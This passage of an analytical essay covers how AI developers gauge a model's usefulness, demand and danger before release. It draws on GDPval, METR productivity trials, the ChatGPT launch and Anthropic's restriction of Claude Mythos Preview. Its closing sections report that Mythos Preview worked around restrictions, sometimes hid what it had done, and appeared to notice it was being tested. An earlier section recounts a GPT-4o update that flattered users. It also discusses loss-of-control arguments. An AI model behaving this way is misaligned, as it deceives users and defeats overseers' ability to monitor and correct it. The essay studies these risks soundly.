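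For 220 of the tasks, other members of the same occupation compared a model's product with the professional's. The products were unlabeled, although xAI's model Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. The judges rated 47.6% of the products from the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional's. OpenAI reported 70.9% for its own GPT-5.2 that December.

A model that wins half the comparisons doesn't save half the work, because somebody has to check what it produced and redo the task if the result isn't good enough. For a person who tries the model once, Patwardhan and colleagues estimated the total time as

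M + R + (1 − w) × H

Here M is the time the model takes, R is the time a professional needs to review its output, w is the share of tasks on which the model beats the professional, and H is the time a professional needs without help. On average, H was 404 minutes and R was 109 minutes. M is tiny, so the model must beat the professional on more than 109/404, or 27%, of tasks before trying it saves time.

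The table gives results for four OpenAI models. The last column follows from the formula.

| Model | Share of tasks won | Speed compared with a professional, ignoring review | Speed with review and redoing | Minutes saved per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 times | 0.87 times | −60 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 times | 1.02 times | 6 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 times | 1.08 times | 31 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 times | 1.12 times | 44 |

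So a model that worked 90 times as fast as a professional saved 44 minutes out of almost seven hours, and GPT-4o added an hour to its user's work. The estimate is harsh in treating every product that lost as worthless. When other professionals looked at the tasks GPT-5 had lost, they most often judged its product acceptable but weaker than the human one. But they rated about 3% of these failures as catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and insults to customers, and the estimate leaves out the harm such mistakes would do.

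GDPval's prompts also give the model all the information it needs, which real clients and managers seldom do. Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the prompts to 42% of their length, on average, by leaving out details such as where in the files to find the data. GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the context. This experiment tests for the difference that older benchmarks hid by giving every model a good prompt, but it is a side experiment and doesn't affect the headline score.

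Other tests of real work have produced far lower scores. A few weeks after GDPval appeared, *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* (Jones, 2025) described a test in which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety gave AI agents freelance projects such as game development and product design. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. A panel of 40 judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept each result, and the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

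The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes a test of office work in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a much newer model, came first but fully solved only 3% of the tasks. The stronger models met the obvious requirements but missed details that required combining several sources. Reviewers are also most likely to miss these errors, so R in the formula may not fall as models improve.

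These low scores don't contradict GDPval. A report can be better than a professional's and still miss one of ten requirements.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on its own staff's work, as one of its researchers had recommended in *How close is AI to taking my job*. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models these tasks and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks.

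The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and overlook the key findings. A report from October, summarised on Epoch AI's *Kelly Hong* page, had similarly concluded that the best models are reliable on well-defined tasks but fail at the open-ended parts. Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better human work. This bias matters if models are to replace human graders, who are slow and therefore expensive. GDPval needs 1,980 comparisons per model, each taking over an hour, and OpenAI has built an automatic grader as a cheaper substitute. The grader agreed with the human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71%.

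Nine days after Hong's report, a different test put Astra first. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 professional tasks from fields such as chip design, law and quantitative trading. Kan and colleagues think a test should cover the fields where the best models will matter most, rather than choose occupations by their share of the economy, as GDPval does. Their approach is sensible for tracking the most advanced models, but it is a poor way to predict what the public will find useful, because few ChatGPT users design chips and most ChatGPT messages have nothing to do with paid work.

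### Timing people with and without AI

A grader who sees only the finished product can't tell how much time the model saved its user. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) measured this directly. The researchers, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, recruited 16 experienced programmers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The programmers did 246 tasks from those projects, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

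The programmers expected AI to reduce their working time by 24%, and after the study they believed it had done so by 20%. In fact, AI had increased their working time by 19%.

A developer therefore can't find out whether a model saves time by asking the people who tested it. The programmers made the opposite mistake to OpenAI's staff, who in 2022 underestimated a model that did save people time. The slowdown is compatible with the gains Noy and Zhang found in office writing, because those gains went mainly to weaker writers, while Becker and colleagues studied experts who knew their own code extremely well.

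METR began a larger study in August 2025 with newer tools. It covered 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks, and METR (2026) published the results in February.

| Study | Programmers | Change in working time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning participants | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new participants | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

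The estimates have moved from a slowdown to a speedup, but the intervals for both later estimates include zero. METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One participant completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also lowered the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged participation further.

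Leaving tasks out of a study can hide a large saving from AI. One participant told METR about avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Suppose a programmer has one such task and nine others that take 2 hours each with or without AI. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20, a saving of 47%, but the study finds no saving if the programmer leaves out the long task.

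The first study had some of the same trouble. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant recalled holding back important or daunting tasks for fear of having to do them without AI, and large, open-ended ones that were hard to describe. The participant found a slowdown plausible at the time of the study but much less so a few months later, because newer models needed far less guidance. A careful trial takes months, so its result may apply to a model that people no longer use.

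The refusals show that programmers valued AI, but they don't prove that it had become useful. The participants in the first study also believed that AI was helping them, and they were wrong. Surveys have the same weakness. In a May report on AI use at work, METR (2026) called them useful but flawed, mainly because people find it hard to answer complicated questions about quantities accurately.

### OpenAI's researchers as test users

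OpenAI's staff now give agents so much work that the company can measure how often the agents succeed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes the method. A model reads the record of each session, estimates how long a person would have needed for the task, and assesses whether the agent completed it. The published success rates exclude sessions with unclear outcomes.

A second report followed in November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives its main estimates of how often agents finished a task without human help:

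| Type of task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

From August to mid-October the rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users, so the average doesn't describe either job well.

These figures come from work that people needed done, which is a big advantage over a benchmark. But researchers choose what to delegate, and as they learn what agents are good at, the average success rate can rise even if the agents don't improve. Suppose 20% of delegated tasks were monitoring, with a success rate of 79%, and the rest were coding, with a success rate of 25%. The average would be 36%. If monitoring grew to 60% of the tasks, the average would rise to 57%. The 20% and 60% shares are invented, but OpenAI's September report found that researchers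 were delegating notably more monitoring, and the company warned in November that changes in delegation could explain part of the rise.

OpenAI also asked 101 people what they would give up to keep the best agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's staff, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The people OpenAI interviewed still complained about the agents' poor research judgement and about "AI slop".

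The public has much less reason to hand work to an agent than OpenAI's researchers do. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of OpenAI's agent tool Codex, acknowledges that the company's staff are not typical users, because they know the models extremely well, can use them without limits, and learn tricks from colleagues. Much of their work is also close to what the tool was built for. In June 2026 Codex produced 99.8% of the text that OpenAI's staff generated with Codex and ChatGPT combined. The share was 16.5% for people on personal accounts, fewer than 1% of whom had used Codex in the previous four weeks.

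Staff use can therefore be much lower or much higher than public use, which makes it a poor predictor. OpenAI's employees had found no daily use for its technology before ChatGPT, which the public then adopted in huge numbers. In 2026, almost every employee used Codex weekly, while the general public had barely used it. The public may catch up, as Johnston and colleagues suggest when they describe OpenAI as a view of the future. But a company can't learn how a release will go next month from employees who have free computing power and expert colleagues.

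### What limited releases reveal

Developers can avoid many of these problems by giving a model to some real users before releasing it to everyone. These users bring their own tasks and write their own careless prompts. Companies usually run an A/B test, in which they give the new version to a small random group and compare how that group and the other users behave.

In April 2025 an A/B test failed to reveal that an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, flattered people and endorsed their bad ideas. OpenAI released the update and began withdrawing it three days later. The company later said its evaluations had looked good and the small group of users in the A/B test had seemed to like the model. Some expert testers had said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the evaluation and A/B test results. People can enjoy flattery in a single conversation and be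 worse off for it, so users' immediate approval was a poor measure of whether the update helped them.

A company also learns little from a limited release about people who can't or won't join it. OpenAI first offered Codex in April 2025 through a command line, a text window that programmers type instructions into. It later added other ways to use the tool and opened it to more people. In the first half of 2026 the number of users grew more than fivefold, and Johnston and colleagues found the fastest growth among people who weren't software developers. The first users could not have shown OpenAI how these people would use Codex.

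The reaction to a new model can still differ from its test results. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI promised professional work that matches industry standards, and Astra scored highest on Kan and colleagues' test. But in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged that most of the feedback after Astra's release was negative, although people who post about a new model online are hardly a random sample. He thought Astra solved extremely hard problems but often failed to understand what the user wanted. Altman conceded in his launch announcement that OpenAI had more work to do to make its models "nice to work with", so the company knew about the weakness before release.

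### Two surprises in 2025

On 25 March 2025 OpenAI let ChatGPT users create images with GPT-4o. People turned family photographs into scenes in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli and shared them widely. Within two days Altman wrote that the company's processors were "melting", and OpenAI limited how many images each person could make and delayed the feature for free users. On 31 March he said ChatGPT had gained a million users in one hour, compared with five days for its first million in 2022. OpenAI reported that more than 130 million people made over 700 million images in the first week, an average of about five per person.

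OpenAI had much more evidence than in 2022. ChatGPT already had hundreds of millions of users, who had been able to make images with an older OpenAI model since 2023. The company had also published examples of GPT-4o's images in May 2024, ten months before the release. It could see that the new images were better, but it evidently failed to predict how many people would want them in the same week.

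An A/B test would probably have underestimated the demand as well. People who see a friend's cartoon portrait want to make one too, but if OpenAI has given the feature to a random 1% of users, only about one in a hundred of them can. The test would measure how much people used the feature, but not how fast it would spread if everyone had it. A better experiment would give it to everyone in one country, so that friends could copy each other, though people elsewhere would soon see the pictures and ask for it.

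OpenAI was surprised a second time after it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Many users protested. Some had built their working routines around the old model, and others missed its warmth and felt they had lost a companion. Within about a day, OpenAI promised to restore GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Altman admitted the company had underestimated how much some of GPT-4o's qualities mattered to people, even though GPT-5 performed better in most ways.

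GDPval came out several weeks after the protest, but its results would have made the decision look safer. GPT-5 won 39.0% of its comparisons with professionals, and GPT-4o won 12.5%. By the formula above, a professional who switched to GPT-5 would have saved more than an hour and a half on each task. Usage statistics would have been reassuring too, since Chatterji and colleagues found that few messages were about relationships or personal feelings. Neither measures how much a particular user would mind losing a particular model.

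OpenAI could have measured how much users would miss GPT-4o by hiding it from a small random group for a week and counting how many complained or cancelled their subscriptions. Or it could have asked users what they would give up to keep the model, as it later asked its own researchers about agents. The devoted users may have been a small share of the total. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, it said only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, though at ChatGPT's size that is hundreds of thousands of people.

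### Would these methods have worked in 2022?

A controlled trial like Noy and Zhang's would have revealed OpenAI's mistake about poor prompts, and OpenAI had the technology to run one before the launch. Noy and Zhang paid their 453 participants at most $24 each, so the same trial in October 2022 would have cost OpenAI less than $11,000, plus the graders' fees.

Newer tests of professional work, such as GDPval, would probably have misled OpenAI. GPT-4o, a much better model than the one behind the first ChatGPT, lost its users an hour per task on GDPval. The 2022 model would almost certainly have done worse, and OpenAI's staff would have taken this to confirm that the chatbot wasn't very good. But GDPval's tasks are much longer than the small writing jobs for which ChatGPT was most useful. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models win most often on the shortest tasks, so a version of GDPval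 made up of emails and first drafts might have shown that the model was useful.

Habituation, the staff's familiarity with their own models, is harder to correct for. Blind grading by strangers removes employees' opinions from the grading, but employees still choose the tasks and decide what counts as good enough, as Sutskever did with his ten hard questions. A trial that compares people who have the model with people who don't avoids the need to define "good enough", because it measures the model against what people would otherwise have used. In 2022, most of the public had nothing comparable to GPT-4.

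None of these methods would have predicted a million users in five days. OpenAI could have used a trial to estimate how many professionals would start using the chatbot at work after a first session, but not how many people would try it at all. The image launch suggests that predicting demand remains hard even for a company with a huge audience and years of data about it. OpenAI coped better in 2025 mainly because it could ration images and make free users wait while it found more computing power.

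## What does the case imply for recognising a dangerous system in advance?

Before releasing ChatGPT, OpenAI's staff had to judge what harm it might do and how many people would want it. They badly misjudged the demand. If developers can be so wrong about a model they have used for months, they might also fail to notice that a model is dangerous. How worrying that is depends on how OpenAI judged the risk in 2022, and on whether recognising danger resembles predicting demand.

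### How OpenAI judged the risk

OpenAI held ChatGPT to the standard it had set for models that were already public. Agarwal told Heaven that the company had not thought of ChatGPT "as a completely new risk", because GPT-3.5 was already in use and the company considered that model safe enough. ChatGPT produced some unwanted outputs in testing, but GPT-3.5 produced the same kinds, and the new model had learned from the raters' preferences to refuse many bad requests. Schulman similarly thought that ChatGPT should be ready to release if it was more factual and safer than InstructGPT and other public models.

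This was sensible reasoning about the model, since a chatbot that behaves slightly better than a model developers have paid to use for months probably doesn't contain a new danger. But the comparison left out how people would use the chatbot. GPT-3.5 was already "out there", as Agarwal put it, but developers had used it under OpenAI's rules, which for years had made it very hard to offer the public an open-ended chatbot. The public had not yet had a free GPT-3.5 chatbot that would talk to anyone about anything.

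The comparison also ignored the number of users. The expected number of harmful replies is

harmful replies per day = conversations per day × share of conversations that go wrong

Suppose one conversation in a million goes seriously wrong. If 50,000 people each have one conversation a day, that happens about once every 20 days. At 5 million conversations a day, roughly the number of daily visits The New York Times reported in early 2023, it happens five times a day. So OpenAI could have tested the model perfectly and still underestimated the harm by a factor of 100 because it underestimated the audience.

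The low forecasts may also have affected who paid attention. According to The Atlantic's account in Willison (2023), even some safety staff missed the launch. OpenAI's board, which controlled the company on behalf of a nonprofit, apparently had no warning. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," Helen Toner, a director at the time, said in a podcast interview reported by Fortune (2024).

Toner gave this as an example of Altman withholding information from the board. She had voted to remove him in November 2023, so she is not a neutral witness. The forecasts suggest a more innocent explanation. A company that expects tens of thousands of people to try a demo of an old model may not think to tell its directors.

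If OpenAI honestly misjudged the model, that is more troubling for anyone hoping to recognise danger in advance than if it hid what it knew. A more candid chief executive would prevent concealment. But a company that scrutinises each release only as much as it thinks necessary will scrutinise the ones it underestimates too little, however honest everyone is.

### Which problems came from scale

Agarwal told Heaven that ChatGPT's popularity had made many known issues "really bubble up and become critical". The table separates what OpenAI knew about the main problems from what the size of the audience added.

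| Problem | Did OpenAI know before launch? | What the number of users added |
|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | Yes, it was Schulman's biggest concern | Many more people who could not check the answers |
| Jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules) | Yes | Many more people looking for them and sharing the ones that worked |
| Political bias | It knew the model was biased | Public arguments over the model's politics |
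| Cheating at school | The launch post did not list it | Free access for students everywhere |
| Overloaded servers | No | The whole problem |
| A race among developers | Some executives already feared that a rival would launch first | Proof that the public wanted chatbots |

Most of the model's faults were old, and they mattered because its audience was huge. None of these problems came from a dangerous new ability that OpenAI's tests had missed. The political arguments came from both the model's faults and the public's interest in them. Schulman admitted to Heaven that OpenAI could have made better decisions when collecting the training data, but he had also underestimated how much people would probe the model's politics and care about what they found.

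OpenAI seems to have judged the model's faults fairly well and its exposure to the public very badly. The people who told Heaven this were responsible for the release, which gave them a reason to say they had expected the problems. But the launch post listed the main faults on the day ChatGPT came out, so they did not make this up afterwards.

Leike was less confident about what tests can achieve. He said OpenAI had known that jailbreaks were possible, but that it is very hard to anticipate what the real safety problems will be once people are using a system. The company therefore put a lot of effort into watching how people used ChatGPT and reacting to what it saw.

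### The argument for releasing early

Leike's remark is close to the main argument for iterative deployment, which Altman has made many times:

1. Developers can't predict well how people will use a new model or where it will cause trouble.
2. Once people are using it, developers find out quickly.
3. While models are fairly weak, their mistakes cost little enough to bear.
4. Several small steps surprise people less than one large step.

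Developers should therefore release models early and in small steps. Turley's plan to see after the holidays what people wanted followed the same logic.

ChatGPT is good evidence for the claim that developers predict badly, but it only partly supports the claim about quick learning. OpenAI knew within five days that its user forecasts were wrong, and it soon had real jailbreaks to add to its training and testing data. But Mayne says that several weeks later Altman still expected interest to fade. OpenAI also could not tell from its traffic whether the chatbot saved anyone time, and Noy and Zhang had to run an experiment to find out. A developer can quickly learn how many people use its system and which prompts break the rules, but it takes much longer to learn whether the answers help them.

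The claim about bearable harms depends on which harms one counts. In March 2023 Swisher, in *On With Kara Swisher*, reminded Altman that he often recommended testing gradually while the stakes were relatively low, and asked why they weren't already high. "Relatively is the key word," he replied, adding that OpenAI had become much more cautious as its systems grew more powerful. The direct harms of the first ChatGPT look bearable, but its release also helped to start the race that Amodei had hoped to avoid by holding Claude back. If competition leads companies to take less care with more powerful systems, most of the harm from releasing ChatGPT may be yet to come.

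Altman's best evidence about small steps is his decision to release the chat page and GPT-4 separately. He told Stratechery that launching the chat page with GPT-4 would have been a "mega, mega viral moment". OpenAI struggled to keep its site running even with the weaker model, so he thought it was really important that demand was somewhat lower.

He is probably right about the servers. It is less clear that the two steps made much difference to schools, regulators or competitors. GPT-4 followed three and a half months after ChatGPT, and few institutions can adapt that quickly. ChatGPT was also supposed to be the small step, but a developer that limits how much capability it adds in a release still can't choose how strongly people will react.

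Altman thinks the argument for iterative deployment has limits. In a 2024 talk at Stanford, published as STVP's *Is Developing AI Worth the Money* (2024), he said that "AI and surprise don't go well together" and that people want a gradual rollout and some influence over these systems. He then conceded that future developments could convince OpenAI that iterative deployment was no longer a good strategy. He didn't name any, but an obvious candidate is a system whose mistakes would do too much harm to be an acceptable way of learning.

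### The overhang

Early in 2023, Paul Christiano, who had helped start OpenAI's work on RLHF and left the company in 2021, made a related argument about the downside of holding back. Critics told him that the RLHF research had made models more useful and profitable, and so had brought dangerous systems closer. He replied that avoiding it would at best have created an overhang, a gap between what models can do and what people get from them. People would underestimate AI for longer and progress would be slower for a while, but change would be faster and more abrupt once they discovered their mistake. He also thought most good safety research would happen when researchers could study systems close to the dangerous kind, so a slow start would improve safety less than it seemed to.

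The mechanism is easy to see with invented numbers. Suppose the ability of the best models rises by 10 points a year. If companies release a model every year, the public sees steps of 10 points. If they wait three years, it sees one step of 30:

size of step = growth per year × years between releases

But the growth rate may depend on the releases. If they attract enough investment to double growth to 20 points a year, the public sees three steps of 20, and after three years the best model is at 60 instead of 30. Each step is smaller than the single step of 30, but society has to cope with a much more capable system at the end. Whether early release is safer then depends on how much abrupt change matters compared with lost time.

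Christiano and his critics disagreed mainly about that growth rate. One critic estimated that ChatGPT alone had advanced AI capabilities as much as roughly $10 billion of investment would have, by prompting Google and Microsoft to race and raising OpenAI's value. Christiano answered that ChatGPT had such an impact because people had so badly underestimated language models, and that they would soon have realised this anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out. In his view, the launch only brought the shock forward by a few months.

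The events of 2022 fit Christiano's description of an overhang well. GPT-3.5 had been available for months, but the public had little idea what it could do and found out abruptly. But these events don't show that withholding a model is worse than releasing it, because no one can observe how 2023 would have gone if OpenAI had waited. Christiano was defending research on RLHF, not the launch, and he thought it reasonable to believe that the release was "a really destructive decision by OpenAI".

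### The first critical try

The history that Altman uses to justify early release can also support a much more pessimistic argument:

1. A developer can have a system for months without recognising how much it will matter.
2. Some future system will be so powerful that nobody could undo a failure to align it, meaning a failure to make it pursue the goals its developers intended.
3. Until someone runs that system, developers can learn only from weaker ones, which may behave differently.
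4. People can correct a mistake only if they still have control after making it.

Releasing a system and correcting it afterwards would therefore fail in the case that matters most. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make the core of this argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare the problem to launching a space probe. Engineers can test a probe thoroughly on the ground, but conditions in space differ from those in the test chamber, and they can't bring the probe back for repairs after launch. Yudkowsky uses the term "first critical try" for the moment when alignment has to work.

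The ChatGPT case gives the first premise only limited support, because OpenAI underestimated how popular its model would be but had a fair idea of what the model could do. It provides no evidence for the second premise, because OpenAI could have switched the chatbot off at any time and did update it several times within three months.

Yudkowsky and Soares give general reasons, which don't depend on ChatGPT, for thinking that a system much more intelligent than people could resist correction. Someone who rejects those reasons may expect trouble to build up gradually, with small failures of weak systems giving warning of larger ones. The main question is whether the failures of weak systems resemble those of strong ones closely enough to learn from. If they do, each release helps developers prepare for the next, but if they don't, a long record of successful corrections could make developers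 overconfident.

The ChatGPT case therefore can't settle which argument is right. Both assume that developers are poor at prediction, but they differ on whether it will still be possible to correct a mistake afterwards, as it was in 2022.

### Is danger easier to predict than demand?

Demand for ChatGPT depended on the choices of millions of people who influenced each other, whereas a few experts can often measure a dangerous ability by testing the model itself. To learn whether a model can break into a computer network, for example, they can build a network in a laboratory and let the model try. They don't need to know how many people will use the model or what those people will tell their friends.

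This is probably the best reason not to treat OpenAI's failed forecasts about users as evidence that developers will overlook dangerous abilities. But a test shows only what a model did under that test's conditions. Meta's OPT model, for instance, seemed to know most of the answers or almost none, depending on how the Stanford researchers laid out the options.

Developers can also change a model after testing it. InstructGPT's tuning took little compute, yet OpenAI believed it had unlocked abilities that users struggled to get out of GPT-3. The tuning behind ChatGPT could have unlocked a dangerous ability without a new base model, though nobody has reported that it did. When Agarwal argued that GPT-3.5 was already public and safe enough, she assumed that a little further training would not matter much. She was right about the harms, but the training made the model much more appealing to users.

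Testers can partly solve this problem by trying to get the best performance out of a model before release. Anthropic, for example, also tests for dangerous abilities in a "helpful only" version of its models, which lacks the usual safeguards, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do. Better prompts, tools or training may still bring out abilities later that the testers missed.

A further difficulty is that capability can rise smoothly while its effects jump. ChatGPT's average benchmark scores barely differed from its predecessors', but its audience was vastly larger. The effects of a dangerous ability can jump as well. Suppose an attack on a company's network takes ten steps and fails if any one of them fails. The chance of success is

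(chance of completing one step)¹⁰

If an attack takes ten independent steps, a model that completes each step 80% of the time succeeds in 11% of attacks. At 95% per step, it succeeds in 60%. An evaluator who tracked only the average step would report a modest improvement, even though complete attacks had become more than five times as likely to succeed. Tests of whole attacks would reveal the jump, but evaluators would have to think of running them.

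It would also be a mistake to infer from ChatGPT how often developers are wrong. People remember the launch because it was a surprise, whereas nobody tells stories about the releases that went as expected. Suppose a company makes 20 releases. If each has a 5% chance of a huge surprise, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

Suppose a company releases 20 models and has an independent 5% chance of misjudging each one. The chance that it misjudges at least one is about 64%. If the chance for each model is 30%, that figure rises to more than 99.9%. Hearing about one famous surprise is therefore only about 1.6 times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one.

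Someone who knew only about GPT-2 might draw the opposite conclusion, that developers exaggerate the importance of their models. In 2019 OpenAI at first withheld the full version of GPT-2 because it wasn't sure releasing it was safe. Altman later told Stratechery that the model was "probably" totally safe, that he regretted some of the company's language, and that he understood why people saw it as hype and fear-mongering.

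One example is enough, however, to show that something can happen. The pessimistic argument requires only that a developer could fail to recognise an important system, since a single such failure could be fatal. Someone who recommends early release as a general policy needs to know that corrections are usually quick and easy, and the single case of ChatGPT isn't enough evidence of that.

### Anthropic's restriction of Claude Mythos Preview

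In April 2026 Anthropic did act on a dangerous ability before releasing a model to the public. On 7 April it announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available, because it had found that the model could find software flaws and write exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old.

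Anthropic limited access to the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. It offered them up to $100 million in usage credits. Its safety policy did not require it to restrict access, so someone had to look at the results and decide that they justified doing so.

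Anthropic reached its decision much faster than OpenAI discovered what GPT-3.5 was worth to the public. It first made its model available to staff on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. But Anthropic's question was easier to answer, because an exploit either works or doesn't, a handful of experts can check it within hours, and security researchers had been building tests for such abilities for years. OpenAI had no comparable way in 2022 to check whether the public would love a chatbot.

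Anthropic also had an interest in making its model sound powerful, and the story of GPT-2 gave people reason to be suspicious. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped* (2026) therefore examined the public evidence, treating writing exploits separately from finding flaws.

For exploits, Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks into one index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. It was about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. Some sceptics had understandably seen little difference between the two models, because several of the tests were too easy to separate them and some evaluators had tested an early version of Mythos Preview that was much weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners. A reassuring result for an early version may therefore not apply to the version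 that is released.

The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. At 21 organisations, newly recorded serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic's partners had suddenly received a lot of money and attention for looking, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked program, Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model was better at finding flaws mainly because it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious.

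The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* further supports the restriction. Without needing a public release, the institute, which is part of the British government, found continued improvement on short hacking challenges and significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps.

So Anthropic was right about a large advance in writing exploits, but may have overstated the one in finding flaws. The advance in writing exploits was probably enough to justify caution, since Epoch AI thought that if such abilities were widely available, companies would have to repair flaws much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks. No one can tell how many attacks the restriction prevented.

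The restriction was also temporary. In June Anthropic released two successors, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, with Fable 5 intended for general use. Anthropic reported that the models' safeguards against misuse for hacking were extremely difficult, though not impossible, to break. By October, security professionals could apply for three levels of access with fewer restrictions. Anthropic still deployed iteratively, but it started with a much smaller and better-chosen group of users than OpenAI did in 2022.

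### What Anthropic noticed only in use

Anthropic judged Mythos Preview's capabilities more accurately than its behaviour. Early results suggested that the model was very capable, so the company held it back from general internal use for a 24-hour safety review, which it had never done before. A team ran about a dozen quick assessments, found no evidence that the model was consistently pursuing goals of its own, and recommended going ahead.

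During the internal use that followed, Anthropic saw a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions of the model. The model sometimes worked around restrictions to finish a task, and in rare cases it tried to hide what it had done. The 24-hour review had missed the most worrying behaviour, and the company wrote in the system card, a safety report published with the model, that it had not been aware of the level of risk when it first let staff use the early versions.

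Part of the reason is arithmetic. If a model misbehaves in one session out of a million, the chance of seeing it at least once in n sessions is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ

A company that ran 100,000 test sessions would have less than a 10% chance of seeing the behaviour even once, and it would need about 3 million sessions for a 95% chance. Tests designed to provoke bad behaviour can do better, but Anthropic found it hard to make its automated tests imitate the very long sessions in which the trouble occurred. The review was also short, and only a small group had access, so the model was used for fewer kinds of work than it was later.

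Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview's tendencies were also misleading. Every version Anthropic had used looked less risky in them than the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6. The incidents were nevertheless more serious, because Mythos Preview was more capable and staff were giving it new kinds of work. A model can therefore misbehave less often than its predecessor and still do more damage.

Some models may also detect that they are being tested. Anthropic examined the internal workings of Mythos Preview and found signs that it was considering this possibility, without stating it, in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. That makes the tests weaker evidence of how the model would behave elsewhere. OpenAI's testers had no reason to think that ChatGPT was doing anything similar in 2022.

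Anthropic changed the model's training several times in response to the incidents, and considered the final version much better behaved. Soares, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude Mythos*, objected that the company had only trained away the visible signs of strategic thinking towards unwanted actions, and he regarded those signs as warnings. His objection also applies to ChatGPT's jailbreaks. Training a model on the failures people have found makes those failures rarer, but doesn't prove that the underlying cause has gone. Anthropic has some evidence against a hidden goal, because its investigators concluded that even the early versions had been trying to complete the tasks people gave them, though by unwanted means.

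Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rates the overall risk from Mythos Preview as very low, but higher than for earlier models. The company relied partly on the kind of reasoning Agarwal had used about ChatGPT, that earlier models built in a similar way had turned out to be safe enough. It gave that reasoning less weight than usual because the jump in capability was larger than between previous releases. It also admitted errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security, and said the same rigour would not be enough for more capable models.

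The episode partly supports Altman's argument, since Anthropic discovered the problem only when people used the model for real work. Those people were the company's own staff, working under monitoring, so developers can get some of the benefit of early release without exposing the public. But the episode also implies that the first critical try comes before public release. Mythos Preview was in use on Anthropic's own computers weeks before the company announced any restriction. If a system could do irreversible damage from there, it would be too late to prevent that damage by withholding the system from the public.
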